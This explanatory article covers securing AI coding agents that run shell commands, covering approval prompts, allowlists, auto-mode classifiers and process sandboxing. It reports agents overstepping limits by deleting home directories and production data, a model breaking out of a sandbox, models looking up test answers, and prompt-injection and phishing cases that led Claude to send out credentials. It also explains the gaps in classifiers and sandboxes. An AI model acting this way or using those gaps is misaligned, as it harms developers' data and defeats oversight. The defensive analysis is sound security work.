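# Securing AI coding agents that run shell commands: process isolation, scoped tokens and protocol authentication

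## What can a coding agent do once it has a shell?

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads code, edits files and runs commands in a loop to finish a task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity. A developer gives the agent a goal in ordinary English, and the agent works towards it for minutes or hours, often with nobody watching each step. It does much of this work through a shell, the text interface that people and programs use to give commands to an operating system. Shell access lets the agent run arbitrary commands, and on a developer's own machine it normally runs them with the developer's permissions.

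Coding agents owe most of their usefulness to shell access, but one bad command can delete years of files or give a stranger the credentials to a company's cloud account. Engineers can limit the damage in two broad ways. They can leave the agent its shell but confine the process and give it narrow credentials, or they can route the agent's actions through a protocol that checks who is calling. Knowing what an unrestricted agent can reach makes the two approaches easier to compare.

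### The agent loop

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot run anything by itself. The software consultancy Scott Logic divides a coding agent into the model, the tools and a runtime, which is an ordinary program on the developer's machine, such as Claude Code. The runtime sends the model the task and a list of tools such as "read a file", "write a file" and "run a shell command". The model outputs a request to run a particular command. The runtime runs the command, adds whatever it printed to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a response that contains no request.

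Each command's output becomes part of the model's next input, so a sentence in a file or an error message can change what the agent does next. The runtime will execute any request it receives unless a check blocks it. Scott Logic gives the example of an attacker who breaks into the company hosting the model and adds tool requests to the model's genuine replies. An unprotected runtime would carry out those requests, so the developer would in effect have installed a remote-access trojan. Most runtimes can ask the developer to approve a command first, but people soon start clicking "allow" without reading.

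### What the command inherits

An operating system decides what a program may do mainly by the user account it runs under. When the developer starts the runtime, the runtime, the shell it starts and every program the shell starts all run under the developer's account. So the operating system applies the same permissions to a delete command a model requested as to one the developer typed.

On a typical developer machine, that account opens a good deal more than source code:

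- SSH keys, which are small files in the home directory that log the developer in to servers and code hosts, often without a password.
- Cloud credentials, which command-line tools for services such as Amazon's AWS also store in the home directory. Depending on the developer's role, they may be enough to read customer data or shut down a live service.
- Environment variables, the named values that a shell passes to each program it starts. Developers routinely keep database passwords and API keys in them.
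- Package-publishing rights, usually in the form of a token that lets the developer release new versions of a library to a public registry such as npm or PyPI.

The last of these can do damage furthest from the laptop, because everyone who installs the library runs its code. Anthropic's assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models describes one in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI.

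Secrets can also leak without an attacker or a destructive command. Alderson's *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think* describes a program that crashes and prints its environment variables in the error report. When the agent reads the report to find the bug, the passwords in those variables end up in the agent's log files.

Some agents restrict this access by default. OpenAI says that Codex, in its default mode, can read files, edit only inside a specified folder and run local commands within that boundary. But OpenAI also finds that the restrictions frustrate people, who then switch to a mode called Full Access. Limits can also be looser than users expect. Scott Logic found that the default settings of Claude Code's sandboxed shell still let commands read the entire disk and passed them the developer's environment variables.

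### A small task and a large reach

An everyday task for a coding agent might be to fix a failing test in one repository, install one package the fix needs, and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a project on a code host such as GitHub.

| | What the task needs | What an unconfined agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Files | One repository | Every file that the developer's account can read or change |
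| Commands | The test runner, the package manager and Git | Any program on the machine, and any program the agent writes or downloads |
| Network | One package registry and one code host | Any internet address, plus whatever office systems and databases the laptop can connect to |
| Credentials | Permission to push one branch and open one pull request | The developer's whole code-host login, SSH keys, cloud keys and publishing tokens |
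| Duration | Perhaps twenty minutes | As long as the credentials stay valid |

Least privilege, an old rule in security engineering, says that a program should get only the access its task needs. Every entry in the right-hand column breaks this rule.

Allowing the agent only the commands in the second row would restrict it less than it appears to. A test is a program, and as Alderson points out, an agent that may edit test files and run them can already run any code. Installing a package raises the same problem, since many package managers execute scripts that come with the package. So two of the three steps in this small task amount to running arbitrary code with the developer's rights.

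An agent with a shell can accidentally destroy live data by running tests. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a complaint by Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, that his agent cleared the tables of a live database. The agent wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests check code against other components, such as a database, and often wipe the data between runs. They are harmless when the database is a disposable copy, but this agent could reach the real one.

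Anthropic's engineers hold that a coding agent is of limited use without access to the user's files, shell and network, and Scott Logic observes that even a well-confined agent needs to write to source control, issue trackers and other outside services. An agent granted enough of this access ends up with most of what the developer has. Least privilege is easy to define for one test in one repository, but it gets harder as the work becomes more ambitious.

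### Three sources of risk

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups the ways an agent can go wrong by whether the problem starts with the user, the model or an outside attacker.

User misuse includes carelessness as well as deliberate harm. A developer may tell the agent to bypass a check that is blocking a pull request, or to run a destructive command the developer does not understand.

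Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic say that their models have become better behaved on most evaluations, but they do not conclude that the risk must shrink. Stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to misread a situation or make an obvious error, but they are better at finding ways to reach a goal that nobody thought to forbid. Claude models have broken out of a sandbox to complete a task, and have searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test.

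Outside attackers can exploit ordinary software flaws in the agent's runtime. The OECD's *OpenAI Codex Flaw Exposed GitHub Credentials via Command Injection* (2026) describes one such flaw, which OpenAI has since patched. Codex failed to sanitise the names of code branches, so text in a branch name could run as a command. This command injection flaw exposed the tokens that gave access to developers' GitHub accounts.

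Attackers can also use prompt injection, which has no close equivalent in older software. The attacker puts text in something the agent reads, or tricks a user into pasting it, and the text steers the agent toward the attacker's aim. This works because the model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, with no dependable barrier between them. In the running example, the hostile text could be in the repository's README, the new package's documentation or a comment on the failing test. Checking the software that fetches the text does not help much. Anthropic note that a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still load a malicious README into the model's context.

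In February 2026, Anthropic tested an attack that works through the user on its own staff. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a colleague's request for help, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Anthropic says its model-level defences depend on what the user wants, and here the instructions came from the user. The case spans all three categories, because an attacker wrote the prompt, a careless user pasted it, and the model followed it.

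### The deleted home directories

The best-documented accidents come from the second category. On 10 July 2026, a day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, an agent running one of them deleted most of the files in the home directory of Matt Shumer, a technology investor. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Codex was working on a cleanup task in a high-autonomy mode when a sub-agent reportedly got a folder's location wrong and issued a delete command for the entire home directory. Shumer stopped the deletion before it finished. eWeek reported that he acknowledged having used full-access mode.

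Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, then looked into "a handful of reports" of such deletions and published a cause, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. The deletions happened most often when Codex ran with full access, with no sandbox or automatic review of its actions. The model would try to override HOME, the environment variable that holds the location of the user's personal files, to define a temporary directory. It then deleted the home directory instead, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

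OpenAI said such deletions are extremely rare and should not happen even in unprotected mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model, had already described the model's tendency to look for alternatives and take destructive actions when it should have asked the user.

Other companies' agents have done much the same, though the evidence comes mostly from users' own accounts. The OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) describes a photographer in Greece who lost everything on a D drive. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a diagnosis of a Claude Code accident in which the agent had added the user's home directory to the end of a list of folders to delete. Tom's Hardware published *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during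 routine backup* in August 2026. A month later, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, a person watching the screen may well be unable to stop the deletion in time.

### Likelihood and blast radius

In most of these accidents the error was small, a wrong path in an otherwise reasonable command. If the process had been able to write only to the repository, the developer would have lost some uncommitted work. Anthropic therefore split the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. The second part is the blast radius, which covers everything that could be damaged or leaked if the agent goes wrong.

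Better training and safeguards have made agents less likely to cause harm, but the damage they could do has grown because people give more access to agents that work well. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier.

Agents are becoming less likely to fail, but the likelihood depends so much on who is attacking and how that no single number describes it. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures resistance to prompt injection, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. The figure rose to between 5 and 6% after 100 attempts in which the attacker could adapt. The phishing prompt, which arrived by a different route, worked 24 times in 25.

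The risk also grows with the number of tasks. If a company's agents complete 200 tasks a day and one task in ten thousand ends in a serious failure, the company should expect such a failure about every fifty days. The damage will depend on whether the agent could reach one repository or everything in the right-hand column of the table.

### Authentication, authorization and isolation

Authentication establishes who a caller is, and authorization decides what that caller may do. Isolation limits what a process can reach, no matter who controls it. The three fail in different ways, as the pull request in the running example shows, though people often group them together as "access control".

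When the agent pushes its branch, GitHub checks the request's token and identifies the caller as the developer. This step is authentication, and its result is slightly wrong because the caller is an agent using the developer's token. GitHub then checks whether the developer may write to this repository, which is authorization. That check passes, as it would for every other repository the developer can write to, so an agent acting on a poisoned README would pass both checks just as easily. Anthropic warn that the log of such an attack shows only "a successful, authorized API call".

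With process isolation, the operating system can stop the agent from opening a file of cloud credentials, whether the request comes from a careless user, a model's mistake or a clever attacker. But isolation has little effect on what the agent does at GitHub. The task requires a connection there, and once connected, the agent can do whatever its token permits. A narrower token would limit those actions.

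The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents another way to use tools. The model requests a named tool, such as "open a pull request", instead of writing a shell command. A separate program called an MCP server, running on the developer's machine or a remote computer, then carries out the action. The server can hold the credential without giving it to the agent, and offer only the actions its author chose to include. It can also check who is calling, although the protocol's first version defined no authorization mechanism. But a coding agent that opens its pull requests through an MCP server and still runs its tests in an unconfined shell can reach every file and key that it could reach before.

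## Can approval prompts and command lists keep a shell safe?

Claude Code launched with what Anthropic calls the simplest possible defence. The agent could read files freely, but the runtime required the user's approval before the agent wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. A prompt for a shell command displays the command, and the user can allow it once, refuse it, or allow it and turn off the prompt for similar commands.

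Anthropic thought this workable because most Claude Code users are developers. They can read shell commands, know what a recursive delete does, and already install third-party packages several times a week. In the running example, the agent would ask for approval before each step, which means before editing the test, installing the package, running the tests and pushing the branch. A developer who read all four prompts carefully would have a fair chance of noticing a wrong path or an unfamiliar package.

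### Approval fatigue

Many people stop reading approval prompts. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch. By August 2026, the approval rate had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

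Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer protecting a real laptop may well check more carefully. But the low stakes do not explain the decline, because they were the same throughout the session.

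Developers describe similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who said they carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was 61%. It was 70% among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who had not. The first group was still more likely to approve without close review after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but the results give little reason to think that more warnings would help.

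Some users let the agent run without approving each command and step in when it goes off track. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new ones, but also interrupt the agent more often. This saves a lot of clicking, but it only works if the user notices the problem in time, which gets harder as commands grow longer and several agents run at once.

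### Lists of commands

Rules set in advance can reduce the number of approval prompts. In Claude Code's settings, allow rules let a command run without a prompt, ask rules always trigger a prompt, and deny rules block the command. The runtime checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. It also has a built-in set of read-only commands, such as those for listing a folder, which it normally runs without a prompt.

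The runtime enforces the rules, so they apply even if the model follows malicious instructions in a README. Claude Code splits a line that contains several commands and checks each part, so a forbidden command cannot run just because it shares a line with an allowed one. For the pull request, a developer might allow the test runner, require approval before each push and deny anything that changes system settings.

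In practice, people make their lists much too broad. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by hand. It counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report the same problem among OpenAI's own staff, where a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python".

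The "don't ask again" button also adds to the list. In Claude Code, clicking it for a shell command saves a rule that applies to every future session in that repository, so a tired user who only wants to dismiss one prompt can grant a lasting permission.

### Why a command's name does not determine its effect

Even a short, careful list has a basic weakness. It matches the text of a command, which often doesn't show what the command will do, because many programs take their instructions from files in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a build command that clears temporary files in one project, while exactly the same command deletes the source code in another. What the test runner in the running example does also depends on the project's files.

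A user reading an approval prompt has the same problem as a command list. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed choice.

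Text matching is also limited because a shell accepts many ways of writing the same operation. Anthropic's documentation warns that a deny rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It calls rules that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". Lecture slides from UT Austin describe such patterns as guardrails against accidents, which seems about right. A deny rule will stop an agent that runs the usual command by mistake, but it may not stop an attacker who expects the rule.

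The check also ends when the command starts. Scott Logic calls permission rules stop/go guards because they don't limit what the program then does.

### A model in place of the user

Because people approve nearly everything, several companies now have a second model judge the agent's actions. Anthropic calls its version auto mode and began making it the default in Claude Code in August 2026. OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April. The coding tool Cursor stopped offering new users its "Ask Every Time" mode in May, according to its *Run Modes*.

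Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without a check. Shell commands and most other actions go to a classifier, a model used only to allow or block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the output of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's text.

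The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning before it decides. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic tested the system on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. One agent, asked to clean up old branches, had tried to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier missed about 17% of these actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees.

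Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, 10 of them overeager. The classifier would miss 17% of the overeager commands, or 1.7 on average, and block 0.4% of the 990 benign ones, or about four. The first stage alone would miss 6.6% of the overeager commands and block 8.5% of the benign ones.

| Check | Overeager commands that run, out of 10 | Benign commands blocked, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
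| Fast filter only | 0.7 | 84 |
| Both stages | 1.7 | 4 |

The second stage prevents about 80 needless blocks but lets one more overeager command through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because people who are constantly interrupted tend to turn the protection off.

The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents only nine of 52 actions, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. One overeager command in a hundred is also probably an overestimate. Trębacz and colleagues report that in an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 720 needed to leave the sandbox and Auto-review denied seven of those.

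The miss rate also depends heavily on the task. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. It might, for example, treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 prompts that left the scope or risk of the job unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all the changes were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. But it also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did check, and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

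A classifier that reads only the text of a command shares the main weakness of command lists. Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking project tool destroyed a file, and auto mode allowed the harm in 62.7% of them. The researchers then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper, which first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and gives the judging model a report of what changed. Harm fell to 6.9% of tasks. The agent and the judge were both other companies' models, so 62.7% is not the failure rate of Anthropic's product, but the comparison isolates the value of seeing a command's effects. Caper has to cut off the network during the trial run because it cannot take back data once it has left the machine. The researchers did not test Caper against attackers who knew how it worked.

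Auto mode looks much better when compared with ordinary users. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Anthropic ran this study on its own product, but the gap is too large for modest flaws in the study's design to explain. However, Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a developer who reads every command.

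### When the user delivers the attack

Checking actions against the user's intent works well when the attack comes from a source other than the user. If a web page contains instructions to send a file to a stranger, the classifier can detect the mismatch because the user's messages contain no such request. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Most of this resistance comes from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without these checks.

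The phishing email of February 2026, whose prompt worked in 24 of 25 runs, got past this check because an employee pasted in the attacker's instructions, so the action matched the user's apparent intent. A more intelligent classifier would not necessarily do better, because the transcript may not show whether the user wrote the task or copied it. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

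With an approval prompt, the person deciding whether to run the command would be the one who had already fallen for the email. They might still notice a command that reads a credentials file, but the experiment with paid testers suggests that most people would not.

Anthropic has since added rules that apply regardless of intent. Auto mode is now meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside service, even at the user's request. This protects better against the phishing attack, but it still depends on a model recognising that data is being sent out. In Anthropic's original tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment remain effective in such a case: egress control, which restricts where a process can send data, and file restrictions that keep the credentials out of reach.

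### Where prompts still help

Prompts are still useful against honest mistakes. The home-directory deletions of July 2026 happened most often in a mode without approval prompts, and a developer who saw the path in the delete command could have refused it. The user may also know things that aren't in the transcript, such as whether a database is a disposable copy or the one customers use.

Approval prompts work best when they are rare and concern something the user can judge. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Those who inspected the line-by-line changes to the code were also less likely to approve destructive commands. An ask rule can reserve prompts for a few such actions, and sandboxing, which cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, removes many of the others. Anthropic has made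 auto mode the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

All of this depends on the user understanding the command. When Anthropic built Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, it decided it could not expect users to judge shell commands, so it put the agent's work inside a virtual machine.

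## How does process isolation confine a shell command?

Process isolation, also called sandboxing, limits the files, network addresses and services that a running process can reach. Approval prompts and command lists can block a command before it starts, whereas a sandbox lets the command start and relies on the operating system to check each action it attempts.

### Chroot

Programs use system calls to request operations from the kernel, the core of the operating system, such as opening files, starting other programs and sending data over a network. One of the oldest ways to restrict a process is the Unix system call chroot, which makes a chosen directory appear to the process as the top of the file system. After a process calls chroot on `/srv/project`, the path `/home/ana/.ssh` leads to `/srv/project/home/ana/.ssh`, which probably doesn't exist. Every program the process starts inherits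 the new top directory.

The Linux manual page *chroot(2)* warns against using chroot for any security purpose. Chroot "changes an ingredient in the pathname resolution process and does nothing else". After the call, the process can still connect to any internet address and stop other programs that run under the same account. Files it opened before the call stay open, and its current directory can remain outside the new top directory.

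A process with superuser rights, meaning full administrative control, can also escape a chroot. On Linux, only a privileged process may call chroot, so a program has to start with rights that could let it out, then give them up before it runs anything untrusted.

On Linux, modern sandboxes confine a process with several kernel features newer than chroot. People still call them "chroot-style" because the process often sees a reduced or altered file system.

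### What Linux and macOS use now

A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a resource that the whole machine normally shares. A mount namespace gives processes their own file tree, a process namespace hides programs running outside it, and a new network namespace starts with no connection to any network. Bubblewrap, a small open-source program, creates these namespaces and starts a command inside them. It doesn't need administrator rights, but Ubuntu 24.04 and later block it until an administrator adds an exception.

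Bubblewrap builds the file tree from bind mounts, which make an existing folder appear at a chosen place and can make it read-only there. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex mounts the entire file system read-only, then mounts the workspace on top of it with write permission. The command can use compilers and libraries at their usual paths, whereas a chroot would need its own copies. If the command tries to change a file outside the workspace, the kernel returns an error.

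Landlock, another Linux feature, restricts a process's file access without changing the file tree. The process gives the kernel a list of folders and the operations to allow in each, and the kernel refuses those operations everywhere else. The process can tighten the rules later but cannot loosen them. Nono, an open-source sandbox for agents, relies on Landlock, and Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) confirms that the limits last for the life of the process. Codex keeps Landlock as a fallback, according to Vaughan.

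A seccomp filter can check which system call a program makes and any plain numbers passed with it, but it can't look up the name of the file involved. This means it can forbid all new network connections, but it can't allow one file and forbid another. Sandboxes therefore use it alongside namespaces or Landlock.

Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Docker, a program that runs containers, accepts commands through one of these sockets. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed process with access to Docker's socket effectively has access to the host machine.

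On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt framework provides most of this confinement by itself. The agent's runtime supplies a profile that lists what a process may do, such as which paths it may write to and whether it may open a network connection. Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt, so Mac users don't need to install anything extra.

Child processes inherit all of these limits. If the shell starts npm, and npm runs a script that starts Python, the kernel applies the same restrictions to all of them, which a list of permitted commands can't do.

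### Filtering the network through a proxy

The agent in the running example needs to download a package, so the sandbox can't simply cut off the network. Claude Code therefore uses a proxy, a program that passes network traffic on for other programs. It runs on the developer's machine but outside the sandbox. On Linux, the sandboxed command sits in a network namespace with no link to the developer's network and reaches the proxy through a relay. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.

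Claude Code gives commands the proxy's address in environment variables. A malicious program could ignore these variables, but it would have no other route out.

The proxy compares the hostname of each connection with a list of allowed domains, which is empty at first. It also refuses an allowed name that resolves only to local addresses, which include the one where programs on a cloud server can get that server's credentials. By default, the proxy doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted connections, which leaves some gaps.

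Some harmless tools, including most database drivers, also ignore the proxy variables, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox even to an allowed host. This will annoy developers whose tests need a database. But similar limits would probably have saved Bruno Lemos's live database, because the integration tests that cleared it could not have connected to it.

Anthropic says that effective sandboxing needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a compromised agent can send any SSH key it can read to an outsider. Without file limits, the agent could get network access by altering a file that a program outside the sandbox will later run, such as a shell startup file.

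Claude Code's default settings rely heavily on network isolation. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands can still read most of the developer's secrets, so the network proxy is the main obstacle to sending those secrets elsewhere.

### Installing one package

Suppose the failing test is in a JavaScript project on a Linux laptop. The developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox and uses auto mode. The model requests an npm command to install the missing package.

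The request also names the host the command will need, `registry.npmjs.org`. Auto mode's classifier reviews the command and the host together. If it approves them, the runtime, which is outside the sandbox, allows access to that host for this command only and starts the command under bubblewrap. In Manual mode, Claude Code would hold the connection and ask the developer, who could allow the host for the session or permanently.

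npm first reads the project's list of packages and its own settings file in the developer's home directory, which may contain a publishing token. Both reads succeed. It then connects to the registry through the proxy, downloads the package and writes it to a folder in the project, which also succeeds.

npm normally keeps a cache of downloads in the home directory as well. This folder is outside the area that commands may write to by default, so the kernel refuses the write. Anthropic recommends making a folder like this writable rather than letting the whole tool run outside the sandbox.

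Finally, npm may run an install script that came with the package. If the package is malicious, the attacker's code is now running on the laptop. But it is a child process of npm, so it has the same limits.

| What the install script tries to do | Result with the default settings |
|---|---|
| Read the repository | Succeeds |
| Read SSH keys, cloud credentials and environment variables | Succeeds |
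| Change source code or tests in the repository | Succeeds |
| Change the repository's Git hooks or Claude Code's settings | Fails |
| Delete or change files elsewhere in the home directory | Fails |
| Connect to the package registry through the proxy | Succeeds |
| Connect to a host that the approved command did not list | Fails |
| Connect to any host without the proxy | Fails |

Git hooks are scripts that Git runs automatically, for instance before each commit. A sandboxed command can write to most files in the repository, but Claude Code protects the hooks stored there because Git could later run them outside the sandbox. Claude Code also protects its own settings, since a command that could edit them could give itself more permissions.

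The developer can also hide credentials from sandboxed commands, but has to name each file and variable because Claude Code has no built-in list of files to hide. Another setting blocks reads across the home directory and other folders that hold user files, while keeping the project readable. In this installation, the script would then find far less data worth stealing.

When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may request to run it again outside the sandbox. In auto mode the classifier decides whether to allow this, and in Manual mode the developer sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so a developer who has allowed every command beginning with "npm" has also allowed those commands to run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Such broad rules are common. Strict sandbox mode turns the retry off.

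### Fewer prompts

Because the sandbox limits the damage a command can do, Claude Code can run many commands without asking for permission. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

Fewer prompts may also help users pay attention to those that remain, since Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. But the 84% figure measures interruptions, not prevented harm. The main benefit of fewer interruptions is that developers have less reason to turn the protection off.

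### Defaults in current products

Codex applies its sandbox automatically, while Claude Code users have to turn theirs on. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Sandbox* describe Codex's settings, and Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code's.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first launch | Off | On in the default permissions mode |
| Where commands can write | The project, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | The workspace, which includes temporary folders |
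| What commands can read | Most of the machine | Files generally, unless the user blocks some |
| Network | Through a proxy with an initially empty allowlist | Off |
| What the sandbox covers | Shell commands and their child processes | Commands, their child processes and Codex's own file operations |
| If bubblewrap is missing on Linux | Commands run without a sandbox | Codex tries a bundled helper and displays a warning |
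| Native Windows | No sandbox | A Windows sandbox |

If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, commands may run without it even though the developer turned it on, which is risky. A setting makes Claude Code refuse to start instead, and Anthropic suggests it for companies that require sandboxing. If a container blocks Codex's sandbox, OpenAI advises users to secure the container and then run Codex inside it with full access.

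Codex protects the repository's whole `.git` folder, while Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration in it. This makes Codex stricter but less convenient, because even an ordinary commit writes to that folder, so it needs permission to run outside the sandbox.

If a user turns on network access in Codex so that packages will install, commands get unrestricted outbound access unless the user also turns on a separate proxy feature. Without the proxy, the sandbox limits file access but not network access, which is one of the two partial setups that Anthropic warns about.

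OpenAI's hosted version, Codex cloud, avoids much of this problem by splitting the work into two phases. The setup phase can use the network to install packages. OpenAI then removes the secrets that setup needed and starts the agent, which is offline by default. This works well when the developer knows in advance which packages the task requires, but not when the agent turns out to need another one halfway through.

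Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Agenten-Sandbox* in October that GitHub Copilot and Cursor now have built-in sandboxes too. Unsloth, a tool for training and running models on one's own computer, offers two levels of protection when a model runs commands. The "low" level examines commands using text patterns and similar checks, so it has the same weaknesses as any command list. The "high" level uses bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS and a Microsoft system called MXC on Windows. Mac users get the high level automatically, but Linux users must select it, and Unsloth then installs bubblewrap.

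### Confining commands or the whole agent

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Its tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules, so a sandbox setting that hides a file from shell commands does not hide it from the file-reading tool. Local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs at set points in its work) have the developer's full access. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore describes the built-in sandbox as not enough for fully unattended work.

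Anthropic also offers a sandbox runtime that runs the entire Claude Code process inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap. The developer then has to allow more access through the sandbox, because the agent needs to contact the company that hosts its model and write to its own configuration folder. If the developer leaves the wrong configuration files writable, a compromised session could add a hook that runs unsandboxed the next time Claude Code starts. On Linux, the runtime lists the paths to protect at launch, so it does not protect the hooks of a repository that the agent creates later.

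Anthropic has tried both arrangements in Claude Cowork, its office-work agent. At first, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine. Anthropic liked this design because no program outside the machine could grant exceptions. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to confine each command, and a persuasive malicious prompt or a tired user can get it to run one unconfined.

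But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and could not even help diagnose the problem. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still enforces the file and network limits on that code.

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) takes a similar approach with the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The agent stays outside, but every command runs in a separate Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and hosts the user allows. Willison's company, Prime Radiant, released three prototypes, which use WebAssembly, Apple's container software and a virtual machine.

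Where the agent loop runs thus seems to matter less than whether anything can run a command outside the sandbox. A loop outside the sandbox can be reasonably safe if it always sends commands inside. But its other tools still need their own limits, because the sandbox doesn't confine them.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Bubblewrap, Landlock, seccomp and Seatbelt all depend on the host's kernel. A confined program may be able to escape by exploiting a flaw in that kernel. Stronger forms of isolation reduce the program's contact with the host kernel or give the program a different kernel.

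**Containers.** A container packages a program with its own file tree, tools and libraries. On Linux, it uses namespaces and the other kernel features described above, so a program could still escape through a kernel flaw. Its main advantage over Claude Code's default sandbox is that the developer's home directory is absent from the container unless somebody mounts it. The container can also hold the entire agent, including its file tools and MCP servers.

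The main drawback of a container is the work of setting it up. Someone has to build an image with the right compilers and test tools, choose which folders to mount and restrict the network. Anthropic rates the effort as medium for a container that a code editor manages, and medium to high for a custom one. A container also doesn't protect anything the developer puts inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex has full access inside a container, a malicious project can steal whatever the container holds, including Codex's own credentials.

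Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the container and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program and, Docker explains, intercepts every system call the confined program makes. It handles files, memory and networking with its own code, and passes only a restricted set of requests to the host when necessary. This makes flaws in the host kernel much harder to reach, although Pillar Security points out that the Sentry must now be correct too.

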